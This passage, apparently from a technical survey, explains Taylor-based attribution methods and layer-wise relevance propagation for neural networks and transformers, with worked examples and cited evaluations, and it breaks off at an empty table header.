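φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ(εx) · (xᵢ − εxᵢ) = (1 − ε) · xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x),

and as ε shrinks to zero they become gradient times input, with no remainder. For example, ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) outputs 4 at (3, 2), where its gradient is (2, −1). With ε = 0.01 the scores are 5.94 and −1.98, and in the limit they are 6 and −2. Samek and colleagues show that integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same result for these networks, since the gradient is constant along the path.

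The argument fails for networks with biases. Montavon, Bach and colleagues proposed allowing only zero or negative biases, so that the origin would still be a root. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that this is not enough. If every bias is −1, the output and the gradient are both zero at the origin. For ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) at (3, 2), the output is 3, but an expansion around the origin gives both features a score of zero.

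The root may be a poor reference even where the expansion is exact. Samek, Arras and colleagues object that a point near zero is usually far from the input, and they attribute spurious negative scores to this distance.

### The gradient at the root or at the input

Taylor decomposition evaluates the gradient at the root point, while saliency maps and gradient times input evaluate it at the input x. Bach and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the root. First, the gradient at x has no direct relation to the value f(x). Adding 10 to the output everywhere changes the value to be explained but not the gradient. Second, the gradient at x need not point away from the nearest root, and following it may lead to a local optimum where the classifier still makes the same prediction.

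In the example, with root (1, 1), the gradient at the root gives scores of 1 and 1, which add up to 1 too little. The gradient at the input is (2, 2), and multiplying it by the same differences between input and root gives scores of 2 and 2, which add up to 1 too much. Integrated gradients from (1, 1) averages the gradients along the path between the two points and gives 1.5 and 1.5, which add up to the exact total.

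Gradient times input implicitly uses an input of all zeros as its reference point. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) examines what this means for models of the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic system of three equations. In raw coordinates, the scores explain departures from a state that the system never visits in the long run. If the inputs are normalised, zero represents the average state, which is easier to interpret.

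Sensitivity analysis, which scores each feature by its squared derivative at the input, can be written as a Taylor expansion around a point that is not a root. Montavon, Bach and colleagues derive it by expanding around a point a tiny step downhill from x, x̃ = x − δ · ∇f(x). The scores are then δ · (∂f/∂xᵢ)², and nearly all of the output stays in the term f(x̃), which is not assigned to any feature. For x₁x₂ − 1 at (2, 2) with δ = 0.01, the expansion point is (1.98, 1.98). The output there is still 2.92, and the two features share the remaining 0.08. The 2017 tutorial describes such scores as explaining what would make an image more or less of a car, rather than what makes it a car.

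### Why the method struggles with deep networks

Roots close to the input tend to resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for people to notice that alter the output drastically. Bach and colleagues warned that a local search can end at an image that looks the same as the original. Samek and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of pixels, since many tiny effects add up. If the output has a slope of 0.01 in each of 50,176 pixels, shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the right direction lowers the output by about 5. The difference x − x̃ is then faint noise spread over the whole image, unlike the blurred building, and the scores show the same pattern.

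The nearest root is also hard to find. It has no general formula, and the optimisation problem is usually non-convex, so a search can stop at a more distant root or fail to find one.

The third obstacle is gradient noise, or shattering, which Balduzzi and colleagues analysed. Samek and colleagues illustrate it with successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The image classifier VGG-16's score for the class "barbell" changed slowly from frame to frame, while the gradient changed much faster. Taylor decomposition uses the gradient at a single point, so it does not average out this noise.

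Sixt and Landgraf see these problems as part of a more general one, which is that linear regions are small. A first-order expansion is guaranteed to be exact only within one region, so a valid root must lie in the same region as the input. They cite worst-case results in which the number of regions grows exponentially with network depth.

Typical networks are less extreme. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that for networks with random weights, the average number of regions that a line segment crosses grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. The average distance from an input to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by that number, and in experiments it stayed roughly the same during training. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) gives the distance as

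min over neurons z of |z(x) − b_z| / ‖∇z(x)‖,

where the numerator is how far the neuron is from switching on or off and the denominator is how fast it approaches that point. For the one-unit network ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), this is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The distance also has an upper bound of a constant divided by the number of neurons, so in a large network the nearest boundary is typically very close.

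A region this small may not contain a root. The output is linear inside the region, so over a distance r it can fall by at most r times the length of the gradient. If the output is 10 and the region extends only 0.01 in the direction of the root, the gradient must have a length of at least 1,000 for the region to contain the root. That root is so close to the input that it is practically an adversarial example, and if the gradient is any smaller, there is no valid root in that direction. Networks without biases don't have this problem because their regions are cones with their tips at the origin, where the output is zero. Even if the sides of the cone are close to the input, the cone always extends to that point.

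The requirement also weakens the case for taking the gradient at the root. If the root and input share a linear region, the gradient is the same at both, so the scores are the gradient at the input times x − x̃, and the search only provides the point to subtract. If they don't share a region, the gradients can differ, but the remainder is no longer guaranteed to be small.

### The cost of the search

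Once a root is known, computing the scores takes one forward and one backward pass, the same as gradient times input. Finding the root takes most of the computation. A nearest-root search typically needs a forward and a backward pass at every step, so 100 steps take about 100 times as much computation as a single gradient. Repeatedly halving a segment needs only forward passes, and 20 of them locate the root to within a millionth of the segment's length. Doing this for ten candidates takes about 220 forward and 10 backward passes, including the gradients at the ten roots. Checking the remainder takes no further passes, since it is f(x) minus the sum of the scores. To avoid the search, Montavon, Bach and colleagues proposed expanding each neuron separately, where a formula can supply the root.

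## Expanding layer by layer: deep Taylor decomposition and relevance propagation

A root is easy to find for a single neuron. For example, ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) falls to zero on the line x₂ = 2x₁, and it is exactly linear between that line and any input that activates it. Deep Taylor decomposition, introduced by Montavon, Bach and colleagues in 2015, makes one Taylor expansion per neuron, working from the output back to the input. The result closely resembles layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues had published earlier that year without deriving it from Taylor's theorem.

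### Passing relevance backwards

LRP begins with an ordinary forward pass, which gives the activation (output value) of every neuron. The output neuron starts with a relevance of f(x). LRP divides this relevance among the neurons that feed into the output, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below it, and so on down to the input features. The relevance that arrives at a feature is its attribution score. The scores add up to f(x) because relevance is conserved, meaning that whatever flows into a neuron must flow out again. Samek and colleagues compare this to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits.

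Conservation alone barely constrains how relevance is divided among the inputs. Montavon, Bach and colleagues point out that one could give every pixel an equal share of f(x), or give all of it to the first pixel, and conserve relevance either way. A propagation rule determines the shares. The simplest, LRP-0, divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to the contributions wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight on input xᵢ. For ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) at (3, 1), the contributions are 6 and −1 and the output is 5, so the scores are also 6 and −1. A variant, LRP-ε, adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by nearly zero when the contributions almost cancel.

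Another early rule, the αβ-rule, treats positive and negative contributions separately, distributing α times the relevance among the positive ones and −β times the relevance among the negative ones, with α − β = 1. With α = 2 and β = 1, the same neuron gives scores of 10 and −5, which again sum to 5. Montavon, Bach and colleagues found that these settings worked well for the image classifier CaffeNet but gave overly sparse maps for another, GoogleNet, and a lot of negative relevance on handwritten digits. They considered the choice of rule mainly heuristic and wanted a theory from which to derive it.

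### From a search direction to a rule

Take a neuron with output max(0, Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b), where b is its bias, and suppose for now that its relevance R equals its output. If the neuron is off, R is zero and there is nothing to pass on. If it is on, start at the input x and move in some direction v until the output reaches zero:

x̃ = x − t·v, with Σᵢ wᵢx̃ᵢ + b = 0.

Solving for the distance gives t = R / Σₖ wₖvₖ. On the active side the slope with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ, so the first-order Taylor term for input i is wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) = wᵢ·t·vᵢ, or

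Rᵢ = (wᵢvᵢ / Σₖ wₖvₖ) · R.

The fractions add up to 1, so the neuron's relevance is conserved. The remainder is zero because the neuron is linear between the root and the input. An input that feeds several neurons receives a share from each, and its relevance is the sum of those shares.

Every propagation rule of this form corresponds to a choice of v:

- *LRP-0* uses v = x, which leads straight towards the origin.
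- *The w-squared rule* uses v = w, which leads to the nearest root. The shares are proportional to wᵢ².
- *The z-plus rule* sets vᵢ = xᵢ for inputs with positive weights and vᵢ = 0 for the rest. Only the positive contributions receive relevance.
- *The gamma rule* sets vᵢ = (1 + γ)xᵢ for inputs with positive weights and vᵢ = xᵢ for the rest. The parameter γ controls how strongly the rule favours positive contributions.

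For the neuron above, with weights (2, −1), no bias and input (3, 1), they give:

| Rule | Search direction | Root point | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | 6 and −1 |
| w-squared | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | 4 and 1 |
| z-plus | (3, 0) | (0.5, 1) | 5 and 0 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (6, 1) | (0.27, 0.55) | 5.45 and −0.45 |

The second feature inhibits the neuron, and its score can be negative, positive or zero depending on the root. LRP-0 compares x₂ = 1 with 0, where there would be no inhibition, so the score is negative. The w-squared rule compares it with 2, where the inhibition would be stronger, so the score is positive. Z-plus leaves x₂ unchanged, so the score is zero. The gamma rule equals LRP-0 at γ = 0 and approaches z-plus as γ grows.

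*Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016) notes that LRP-0 came from the original LRP work and only later became part of the deep Taylor framework. Z-plus was not new either, because for non-negative inputs it is the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0, as Montavon and colleagues show in their 2017 tutorial.

Montavon, Bach and colleagues chose among the rules based on which input values are possible. If a feature can take any real value, the nearest root is always available, so they use w-squared. ReLU activations cannot be negative, but the nearest root may have negative values, so they use z-plus, whose root stays non-negative when the bias is zero or negative. For pixels, which lie between a lowest value l and a highest value h, they add the z-B rule, which moves inputs with positive weights towards l and inputs with negative weights towards h. If both features in the example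 range from 0 to 4, the root is (1.33, 2.67) and the scores are 3.33 and 1.67.

### Two neurons

The differences between the rules matter more once relevance from several neurons comes together. Consider the network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

at the input (3, 1). The hidden neurons output 5 and 4, so f(x) = 9. The first step down is the expansion of the sum. Its inputs are ReLU outputs, which cannot be negative, so they can only add up to zero if both are zero. That is the only admissible root, and the slope of a sum is 1, so the hidden neurons receive relevances of 5 and 4, equal to their outputs. The second step divides each of these between the two features:

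| Rule | From the first neuron | From the second neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 and −1 | 3 and 1 | 9 and 0 |
| w-squared | 4 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 6 and 3 |
| z-plus | 5 and 0 | 3 and 1 | 8 and 1 |

As long as both neurons are on, the network computes 3x₁, so x₂ has no effect. LRP-0 gives x₂ zero relevance because the −1 and the 1 cancel, and the total equals gradient times input. The other two rules ignore the sign of one of the effects, so the two don't cancel.

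The same thing can happen with a feature that never affects the output. If the network also subtracts ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁) and ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), it computes 3x₁ for every input. Both extra neurons are off at (3, 1), so z-plus in both layers still gives x₂ a score of 1. This violates dummy. It also violates implementation invariance, because x₂ would get a score of 0 in a network that returned 3x₁ directly. Sarpong and Commey also list dummy as a property that LRP lacks in general, and they say LRP satisfies implementation invariance only with the standard rules on particular kinds of architecture.

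### Why one backward pass is enough

In a network with one hidden layer, the relevance of a hidden neuron is just its output. Further down a deep network, a neuron's relevance depends on everything above it, and there is usually no simple formula to expand. Montavon, Bach and colleagues therefore assume that the relevance of neuron j is its activation times a positive constant, Rⱼ = cⱼaⱼ. They call this the training-free relevance model.

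Under this assumption, Rⱼ behaves like the output of a ReLU neuron whose weights and bias are multiplied by cⱼ. This scaling doesn't change the neuron's roots, and cⱼ cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the general rule. One can therefore apply the rule with the original weights and the relevance received from the layer above, without computing any root or knowing cⱼ.

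To continue to the next layer, the relevance there must have the same form. With z-plus, neuron i in the lower layer receives

Rᵢ = aᵢ · Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ⁺Rⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ⁺),

where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. This is again the activation times a positive factor. The factor is not really constant, since the activations also appear in the denominator, but each is only one term among many. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) accordingly describes the product form as holding approximately. The w-squared rule would not preserve it, because its shares do not depend on the activations. For this reason Montavon, Bach and colleagues apply z-plus in every layer except the first, where no further step follows and w-squared or z-B can take over.

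They also tried a more careful alternative, which trains a small auxiliary network to predict each neuron's relevance and then expands that network. On handwritten digits, its maps were similar in quality to those of the training-free version, and relevance was conserved only up to the auxiliary network's prediction error. The training-free version is more practical for large networks, which would otherwise need an auxiliary model for every neuron.

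The procedure takes one forward pass and one modified backward pass. On the image classifier VGG-16, Samek and colleagues computed 204 LRP explanations per second, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients, which they ran with 25 evaluations per image. An LRP explanation took about three times as long as a forward pass.

The backward pass is closely related to the one that computes a gradient. Samek and colleagues write the relevance of each neuron as aⱼcⱼ and show how the gamma rule passes down the factors c. Without biases, each active neuron k contributes

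(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) · (Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) / (Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺)) · cₖ

to cⱼ. With γ = 0, the fraction is 1 and this is the ordinary chain rule, so cⱼ is the gradient. For the one-neuron example, γ = 1 changes the factors from (2, −1) to (1.82, −0.45). Samek and colleagues regard the gamma rule as a smoothed gradient, similar in spirit to SmoothGrad but needing only one backward pass. They also note that it biases the gradient towards positive values.

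### How biases absorb relevance

Montavon, Bach and colleagues prove that the w-squared, z-plus and z-B rules conserve relevance and never produce negative scores in networks with one hidden layer, provided that every bias is zero or negative. The only case that needs care is a zero denominator, where a rule cannot divide the relevance. For z-plus, this happens when no input contributes positively. If the bias is also zero or negative, the neuron is inactive and has no relevance to pass on.

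A positive bias can activate a neuron even when its inputs contribute nothing. There may then be no root among the permitted inputs, and no input to which the relevance should be assigned. Trained networks often have positive biases, so for CaffeNet and GoogleNet, Montavon, Bach and colleagues treated each positive bias as an extra input that receives a share of the relevance. Suppose the example neuron has a bias of 1, which raises its output to 6. The positive contributions are 6 from x₁ and 1 from the bias, so z-plus assigns 5.14 to x₁ and 0.86 to the bias. That 0.86 never reaches a feature, and the same loss can occur in every layer.

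Negative biases can have the opposite effect if one includes them in the denominator, as Samek and colleagues do. With a bias of −1, the example neuron outputs 4, but LRP-0 gives the features 6 and −1, which add up to 5, and the bias receives −1. Leaving the bias out of the denominator gives the features 4.8 and −0.8, which add up to 4. Whether LRP satisfies conservation therefore depends on how the implementation treats biases, and the claim that LRP scores add up to the output is safe only for networks without biases.

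### Early tests

The layer-wise rules accounted for all of the output on the two-digit images described earlier, where the nearest-root method had lost a large part of it. The w-squared maps were blurred and not well aligned with the digits, probably because the first-layer shares depend only on the weights, not on the image. The z-B maps were also blurred but followed the digits more closely. With a second hidden layer, expanding the whole network gave noisy and incomplete maps, while the layer-wise maps changed little.

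Montavon, Bach and colleagues show that deep Taylor maps of photographs cover whole objects, such as both frogs in one picture, whereas sensitivity analysis concentrates on a few pixels. Some relevance went to the background when sheep or a scooter were hard to separate from it. The team judged these results by eye on a handful of images. They also observed that the older LRP rules, once tuned, gave sharper maps and put less relevance on irrelevant regions, but left the reason for future work. At that stage, the derived rules were more stable across models than the hand-tuned ones, but not better in every way.

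### How much the theory decides

Sixt and Landgraf examine whether Taylor's theorem supports these rules. They first prove that a root must share a linear region with the input even when the decomposition proceeds layer by layer. At each layer, the root and the layer's activations must lie within one linear region of all the remaining layers up to the output. Splitting the problem up therefore doesn't allow more distant roots. It appears to do so in the training-free model because that model treats the factors cⱼ as constant, but Sixt and Landgraf note that this can only be correct as long as the root stays within the region.

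Their second result covers roots that stay put. Suppose each layer has one root point, and that it does not move when the layer's input changes slightly. The scores are then

Rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ(x) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ),

plus the relevance at the root itself, which is zero for a suitable root. To see why, consider how relevance passes through one layer. The relevance of a neuron is a slope times (a − ã), where a is its activation and ã its value at the root. If ã is fixed, the derivative of this product with respect to a is just the slope. The layer below then works with that slope, and repeating this step multiplies the slopes together exactly as the chain rule does. With roots at zero, the result is gradient times input. This generalises the known result for LRP-0, and it means that deep Taylor decomposition with fixed roots inherits the noisy gradients it was supposed to avoid.

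The roots of z-plus and w-squared do move with the input. Sixt and Landgraf's third result is that the rate of this movement then affects the scores of the layer below. The theory hardly restricts that rate, so a suitable choice can produce practically any scores. They conclude that a theory under which "anything can be justified" is insufficient.

Even with a single hidden layer, the roots can be chosen in many ways. In the two-neuron network, the first neuron reaches zero if x₂ rises from 1 to 6, and the second reaches zero if x₂ falls from 1 to −3. Expanding the neurons at the roots (3, 6) and (3, −3) assigns all their relevance to x₂, so x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 9. Relevance is conserved, neither expansion has a remainder, and both roots lie on the edge of the linear region containing the input. But the network computes 3x₁ in that region, so x₂ gets all the relevance despite having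 no effect on the output there.

Someone who fixes the z-plus rule in advance cannot adjust it to suit a particular image. But the reason for trusting the rule must then come from something other than Taylor's theorem, such as tests on trained models. Sixt and Landgraf add that, unlike the Shapley value, deep Taylor decomposition has no set of properties that single it out. Later advice on choosing rules, from 2019, includes asking users which kind of explanation they find most understandable.

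Replacing ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus would remove the linear regions and, in principle, allow roots anywhere. The expansion of each layer would then contain derivatives of the expansion above it. Sixt and Landgraf show that a network with n layers would need derivatives up to order n, and they say it is unclear how such chains of derivatives behave.

### Where the roots lie

Sixt and Landgraf tested whether the usual rules pick valid roots by computing the roots explicitly for a small network with three ReLU layers of 10 neurons each, 10 inputs, random weights and non-positive biases. They drew 1,000 random inputs for which the output exceeded 0.1 and compared the gradient at each root with the gradient at the input. Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for two points to share a linear region, so any errors in the test favour the rules.

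For the gamma rule with γ = 1, only 38.70% of the roots passed, although the theory requires 100%. In 13.85% of cases, the network's output was exactly the same at the root as at the original input, so the root cannot explain that output. LRP-0, w-squared and z-plus also fell short of 100%. The scores agreed with those from the Captum library to within 10⁻⁸, so a faulty implementation is an unlikely explanation.

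The network was untrained, so although the result refutes the claim that the rules always find valid roots, we can't tell from it how often they fail in practice. Sixt and Landgraf expect the rules to do worse on larger networks, which have more linear regions. That seems likely, since the rules don't require a root to be in the same linear region as the input.

### Explanations that ignore the later layers

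The investigation of the theory followed an odd experimental finding. In *When Explanations Lie* (2020), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf replaced the parameters of a network's later layers with random ones and compared the explanations before and after. An explanation of the network's decision should change, since the later layers turn the detected patterns into a class. Of the eight families of methods they analysed, including deep Taylor decomposition and LRP, only DeepLIFT's explanations depended on those parameters. For LRP, the finding applies to certain rules, above all z-plus. LRP-0, by contrast, amounts to gradient times input in a network without biases, and the gradient depends on every layer.

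The explanation lies in how z-plus combines layers. Each backward step multiplies the relevances by a matrix whose column j holds the shares that neuron j passes down. Under z-plus, these shares are non-negative and each column adds up to 1, so every step is a kind of averaging. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and the first passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second passes down 40% and 60%. After five such layers, the first position holds 57.2% of the relevance if it all started at the first neuron and 57.0% if it all started at the second, so the starting point has almost no effect on the result.

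The product of the matrices approaches rank one, meaning that all its columns point in the same direction. Any relevance that enters at the top therefore produces the same pattern at the bottom, up to a scale factor. People usually rescale a map before looking at it, which removes this factor. The map then stays the same when the class being explained or the parameters of the upper layers change. This argument does not apply to LRP-0 because its matrices have negative entries, so contributions can cancel.

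The method's developers were already partly aware of the phenomenon. Sixt and Landgraf quote the 2017 tutorial's advice to use fewer fully connected layers so that relevance stays connected to the predicted concept.

### Composite rules and the question-answering test

The main practical remedy is a composite, which uses different rules in different layers. In 2020, Kohlbrenner and colleagues applied LRP-0 to the fully connected layers at the top of an image classifier and z-plus to the convolutional layers below, where each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the layer beneath it. The maps then did change with the class. Other composites combine LRP-0 and LRP-ε with gamma, which is applied in the lower convolutions. Sarpong and Commey describe composites as more faithful in practice than any single rule.

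Sixt and Landgraf accept that this restores sensitivity to the class, but argue that the sensitivity is only coarse. Convolutions mix little information between distant parts of an image, so the averaging happens locally. If the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions, the layers above it can make each of the 64 areas brighter or darker, while z-plus determines a nearly fixed pattern within each area. The explanation would still be insensitive to the parameters of the later convolutional layers.

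Arras and colleagues offered a different defence in 2022. They used artificial scenes of simple objects, paired with questions such as what shape a certain object is, so they knew which object each answer depended on. LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, which is equivalent to z-plus, highlighted the right objects particularly well. They suggested that the convergence to a fixed pattern might dominate only in networks with very many layers.

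Sixt and Landgraf repeated the set-up with a network of the same type, which answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, compared with 93.3% for Arras and colleagues' network. For 1,000 cases, they compared the map for the correct answer with one for a wrong answer of the same category and one for a different question about the same scene. The map for the wrong answer looked the same as the original, but changing the question moved the highlighted region. About ten times as many pixels changed by nearly the full range of the scale when the question changed as when the answer did.

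They trace this to the architecture. The network combines every pair of the 64 image positions with an encoding of the question, and training aligns that encoding with the image features. The object the question refers to therefore produces strong activations early on, and z-plus assigns relevance to strong activations. The maps can highlight the right object without reflecting how the final layers produce an answer. Retraining those layers to output "sphere" instead of "cube" would leave the maps unchanged.

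The comparison between answers is less decisive than the one with random parameters, because "cube" and "sphere" both describe the same object. Even a perfect explanation might highlight the same place for both, though the details should differ somewhat. Still, the reproduction shows that a method can score high for locating objects while being insensitive to the output, and the benchmark of Arras and colleagues could not have detected this problem.

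Critics of randomisation tests showed in 2023 that common measures of similarity between two maps favour noisy methods, because random noise makes maps look different. This weakens rankings based on such measures, but not the matrix argument, which does not rely on them.

More recently, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) changes the network rather than the propagation rule. It splits each layer into a positive and a negative stream and rewrites the model so that all its weights are non-negative. The hidden layers then have no negative contributions, so LRP-0, gamma and z-plus give the same shares there. The paper uses LRP-ε with ε = 10⁻⁶ in these layers. However, the rewriting also makes the propagation matrices non-negative, which is the condition that leads to averaging under z-plus. Separating the streams may preserve more information about the output, but non-negative weights alone do not guarantee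 it.

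## Relevance propagation in transformers

The propagation rules described so far assume that a neuron adds up its inputs with fixed weights. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, also compute some of their weights from the input. They represent a text as a list of tokens (words or parts of words), each a vector of numbers, and attention heads move information between the tokens. A head's output for token j is a weighted average of value vectors:

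yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼvᵢ, with pᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖⱼ).

The model computes the value vᵢ from token i. The attention logit zᵢⱼ is the product of a query vector from token j and a key vector from token i. The softmax turns the logits into positive weights that sum to 1. Token i therefore affects the output through both its value and the weights.

### Where gradient times input fails

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) shows that gradient times input breaks conservation in two parts of a transformer. One is the attention head, which multiplies weights by values. Gradient times input counts this product in full for each factor. The size of the error depends on how the attention logits and token vectors vary together, and they are likely to be related because the model computes the logits from those vectors.

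The other is LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling every activation barely changes the result, so gradient times input passes almost no total relevance back through the layer. The total is multiplied by ε/(Var + ε), where Var is the variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, about 99.999% of the relevance is lost. For a transformer that classified handwritten digits, Ali and colleagues found that the sum of the scores was almost anticorrelated with the output.

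### Holding the attention weights fixed

Their solution, now known as CP-LRP (for conservative propagation), treats the attention weights as constants while it computes the explanation. The head then becomes an ordinary linear layer with weights pᵢⱼ, and LRP-0 applies:

R(vᵢ) = Σⱼ (pᵢⱼvᵢ / Σₖ pₖⱼvₖ) · R(yⱼ).

CP-LRP assigns all the relevance to the values and none to the queries and keys. It also holds the denominator of LayerNorm constant, which makes that layer linear.

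Ali and colleagues tested the two changes on nine datasets. They started from an empty input, restored its parts in order of relevance, highest first, and averaged the probability of the correct class over the steps. On SST-2 film reviews, gradient times input scored 0.847. The attention rule alone raised this to 0.855, the LayerNorm rule alone to 0.907, and both together to 0.908. The combination was best on all nine datasets, but the attention rule alone did slightly worse than gradient times input on two of them, so most of the improvement came from the LayerNorm rule.

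According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations had no rule for the activation functions in the feed-forward layers between the attention layers. Later ones use an identity rule, which passes relevance through an activation function unchanged.

### Passing relevance through the weights

The attention weights determine which tokens a head reads, and CP-LRP leaves this choice out of the explanation. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, regard that as unfaithful and derive rules for the missing steps from first-order Taylor expansions. For a product, AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each factor. For the softmax, it expands around the current logits, which gives

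R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · (R(pᵢ) − pᵢ · Σₖ R(pₖ)).

The relevance of each logit is then split equally between the query and the key.

In an attention head with two tokens whose values are 4 and 8, logits of 1.10 and 0 give weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and an output of 3 + 2 = 5. CP-LRP assigns relevance of 3 and 2 to the values. AttnLRP splits each of these equally between the value and its weight, so it assigns 1.5 and 1 to the values and the same to the weights. The softmax rule then assigns 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5) = −0.41 to the first logit and 0 to the second. The first logit's relevance is negative because more attention to the first token would lower the output. The relevance of the values and logits sums to only 2.09, rather than 5, because the rest belongs to the constant term of the Taylor expansion, which is not assigned to any token.

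### One backward pass for either method

Both methods can run as gradient times input on a network with altered derivatives. As with the gamma rule, one writes each relevance as the activation times a factor, and the factors pass backwards by a modified chain rule:

| Operation | Ordinary derivative | Derivative used for the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Product pv in CP-LRP | v for p, and p for v | 0 for p, and p for v |
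| Product pv in AttnLRP | v for p, and p for v | v/2 for p, and p/2 for v |
| Softmax in AttnLRP | pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) for a weight's own logit, −pᵢpₖ for the others | Unchanged |
| LayerNorm | Includes the effect of x on the standard deviation | Standard deviation held constant |
| Activation function xΦ(x) | Φ(x) + xΦ′(x) | Φ(x) |

In code, the programmer marks certain quantities as constants and then computes an ordinary gradient. According to Ali and colleagues, this takes no longer than gradient times input, and usually less time because the gradient becomes simpler. LXT, a software library from AttnLRP's developers, works in the same way. Its *Quickstart* describes the result as identical to the original AttnLRP but more efficient to compute. However, according to LXT's list of supported models, the scores for Qwen 3, a family of language models, are skewed towards the first token.

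### One product, two groupings

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) shows that AttnLRP's product rule violates implementation invariance. Its example is y = x₁x₂x₃ at the input (2, 3, 4), which gives an output of 24. If the network computes this as (x₁x₂)x₃, the rule assigns 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, which it then splits into 6 for x₁ and 6 for x₂. If the network computes x₁(x₂x₃) instead, the rule assigns 12 to x₁ and 6 each to x₂ and x₃.

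| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Change in output when the input is set to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Shapley value with a baseline of zero | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Setting any one input to zero removes the whole output, so none of the three matters more than the others. The Shapley value divides the 24 equally among them. The product rule gives the same result only when averaged over all three possible groupings, including (x₁x₃)x₂. Holding the left factor constant at each step, as CP-LRP does with attention weights, gives (0, 0, 24) for both groupings in the table. This result is consistent, but it assigns no relevance to two inputs that matter as much as the third.

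To see whether the problem also occurs in a trained network, You and colleagues removed the softmax from a small attention model for handwritten digits. Without it, one can multiply queries, keys and values in either order and get the same function. AttnLRP's scores for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79, while those of integrated gradients were identical. In a standard transformer, the softmax between the two multiplications rules out this particular regrouping. The experiment shows that the rule depends on the implementation, but not how much this affects ordinary models.

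### Removing tokens from BERT

You and colleagues also compared both methods with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one token is removed. Computing these scores requires a forward pass for every token. They hid one token at a time from the attention layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model, which was trained to classify film reviews from the SST and IMDB collections.

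A second test removed tokens cumulatively, once starting with the least relevant and once starting with the most relevant. If the ranking is good, the output should stay high for longer in the first case, so a larger gap between the two output curves indicates a better ranking.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Same, IMDB | Removal gap, SST | Same, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
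| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP matched leave-one-out much better on SST, but hardly better on IMDB. You et al. write that AttnLRP does better on insertion and deletion tests, but in their results this holds only for SST, and by a small margin.

One method can do better than another on one test and worse on the other because the correlation depends on the sizes of single-token effects, whereas cumulative removal uses only the ranking and removes many tokens together. If two words express the same opinion, removing only one may barely change the prediction, while removing both changes it a lot. Leave-one-out had a smaller removal gap than both LRP methods, so it is a questionable standard for judging them.

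You et al. suggest two reasons why the softmax rule might lead AttnLRP away from leave-one-out. First, a softmax produces equal, non-zero weights even when the logits contain no information, so relevance can flow to tokens for no good reason. Second, when the logits are large but similar, the weights look flat, but removing a token could change them greatly, and a first-order expansion misses this effect. CP-LRP avoids both errors because it doesn't propagate relevance through the softmax.

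To locate the error, they switched AttnLRP to the CP-LRP rule in only some layers. On SST, changing the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, while changing the first six raised it only to 0.29. They conclude that the softmax rule is most harmful in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results don't support this, since changing the first six layers gave 0.29 and changing the last six gave 0.26. The two methods also differ in how they split products, so the softmax rule may not account for the whole gap.

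### Extending the rules to other architectures

Many image transformers restrict attention to small windows or merge neighbouring patches of the image between layers, and AttnLRP has no rules for these steps. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, sort the operations in such models into four types:

- linear maps
- products of two computed quantities
- normalisations and gates
- rearrangements, which move numbers without combining them

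Each type has one rule that conserves relevance, except for what biases and stabilising constants absorb, so any network built from the four types does too. For attention, HiLRP uses CP-LRP, which kept 0.82 of the relevance in the team's tests, compared with 0.29 for AttnLRP's softmax rule. However, the softmax rule located objects better on one standard image transformer.

For five models, Nishankar and colleagues divided the sum of the pixel scores by the output, so that 1 means exact conservation. They compared HiLRP with AttnLRP, using plain gradients wherever AttnLRP had no rule. They also checked how often the highest-scoring pixel lay on the object:

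| Model | AttnLRP: sum | AttnLRP: on object | HiLRP: sum | HiLRP: on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
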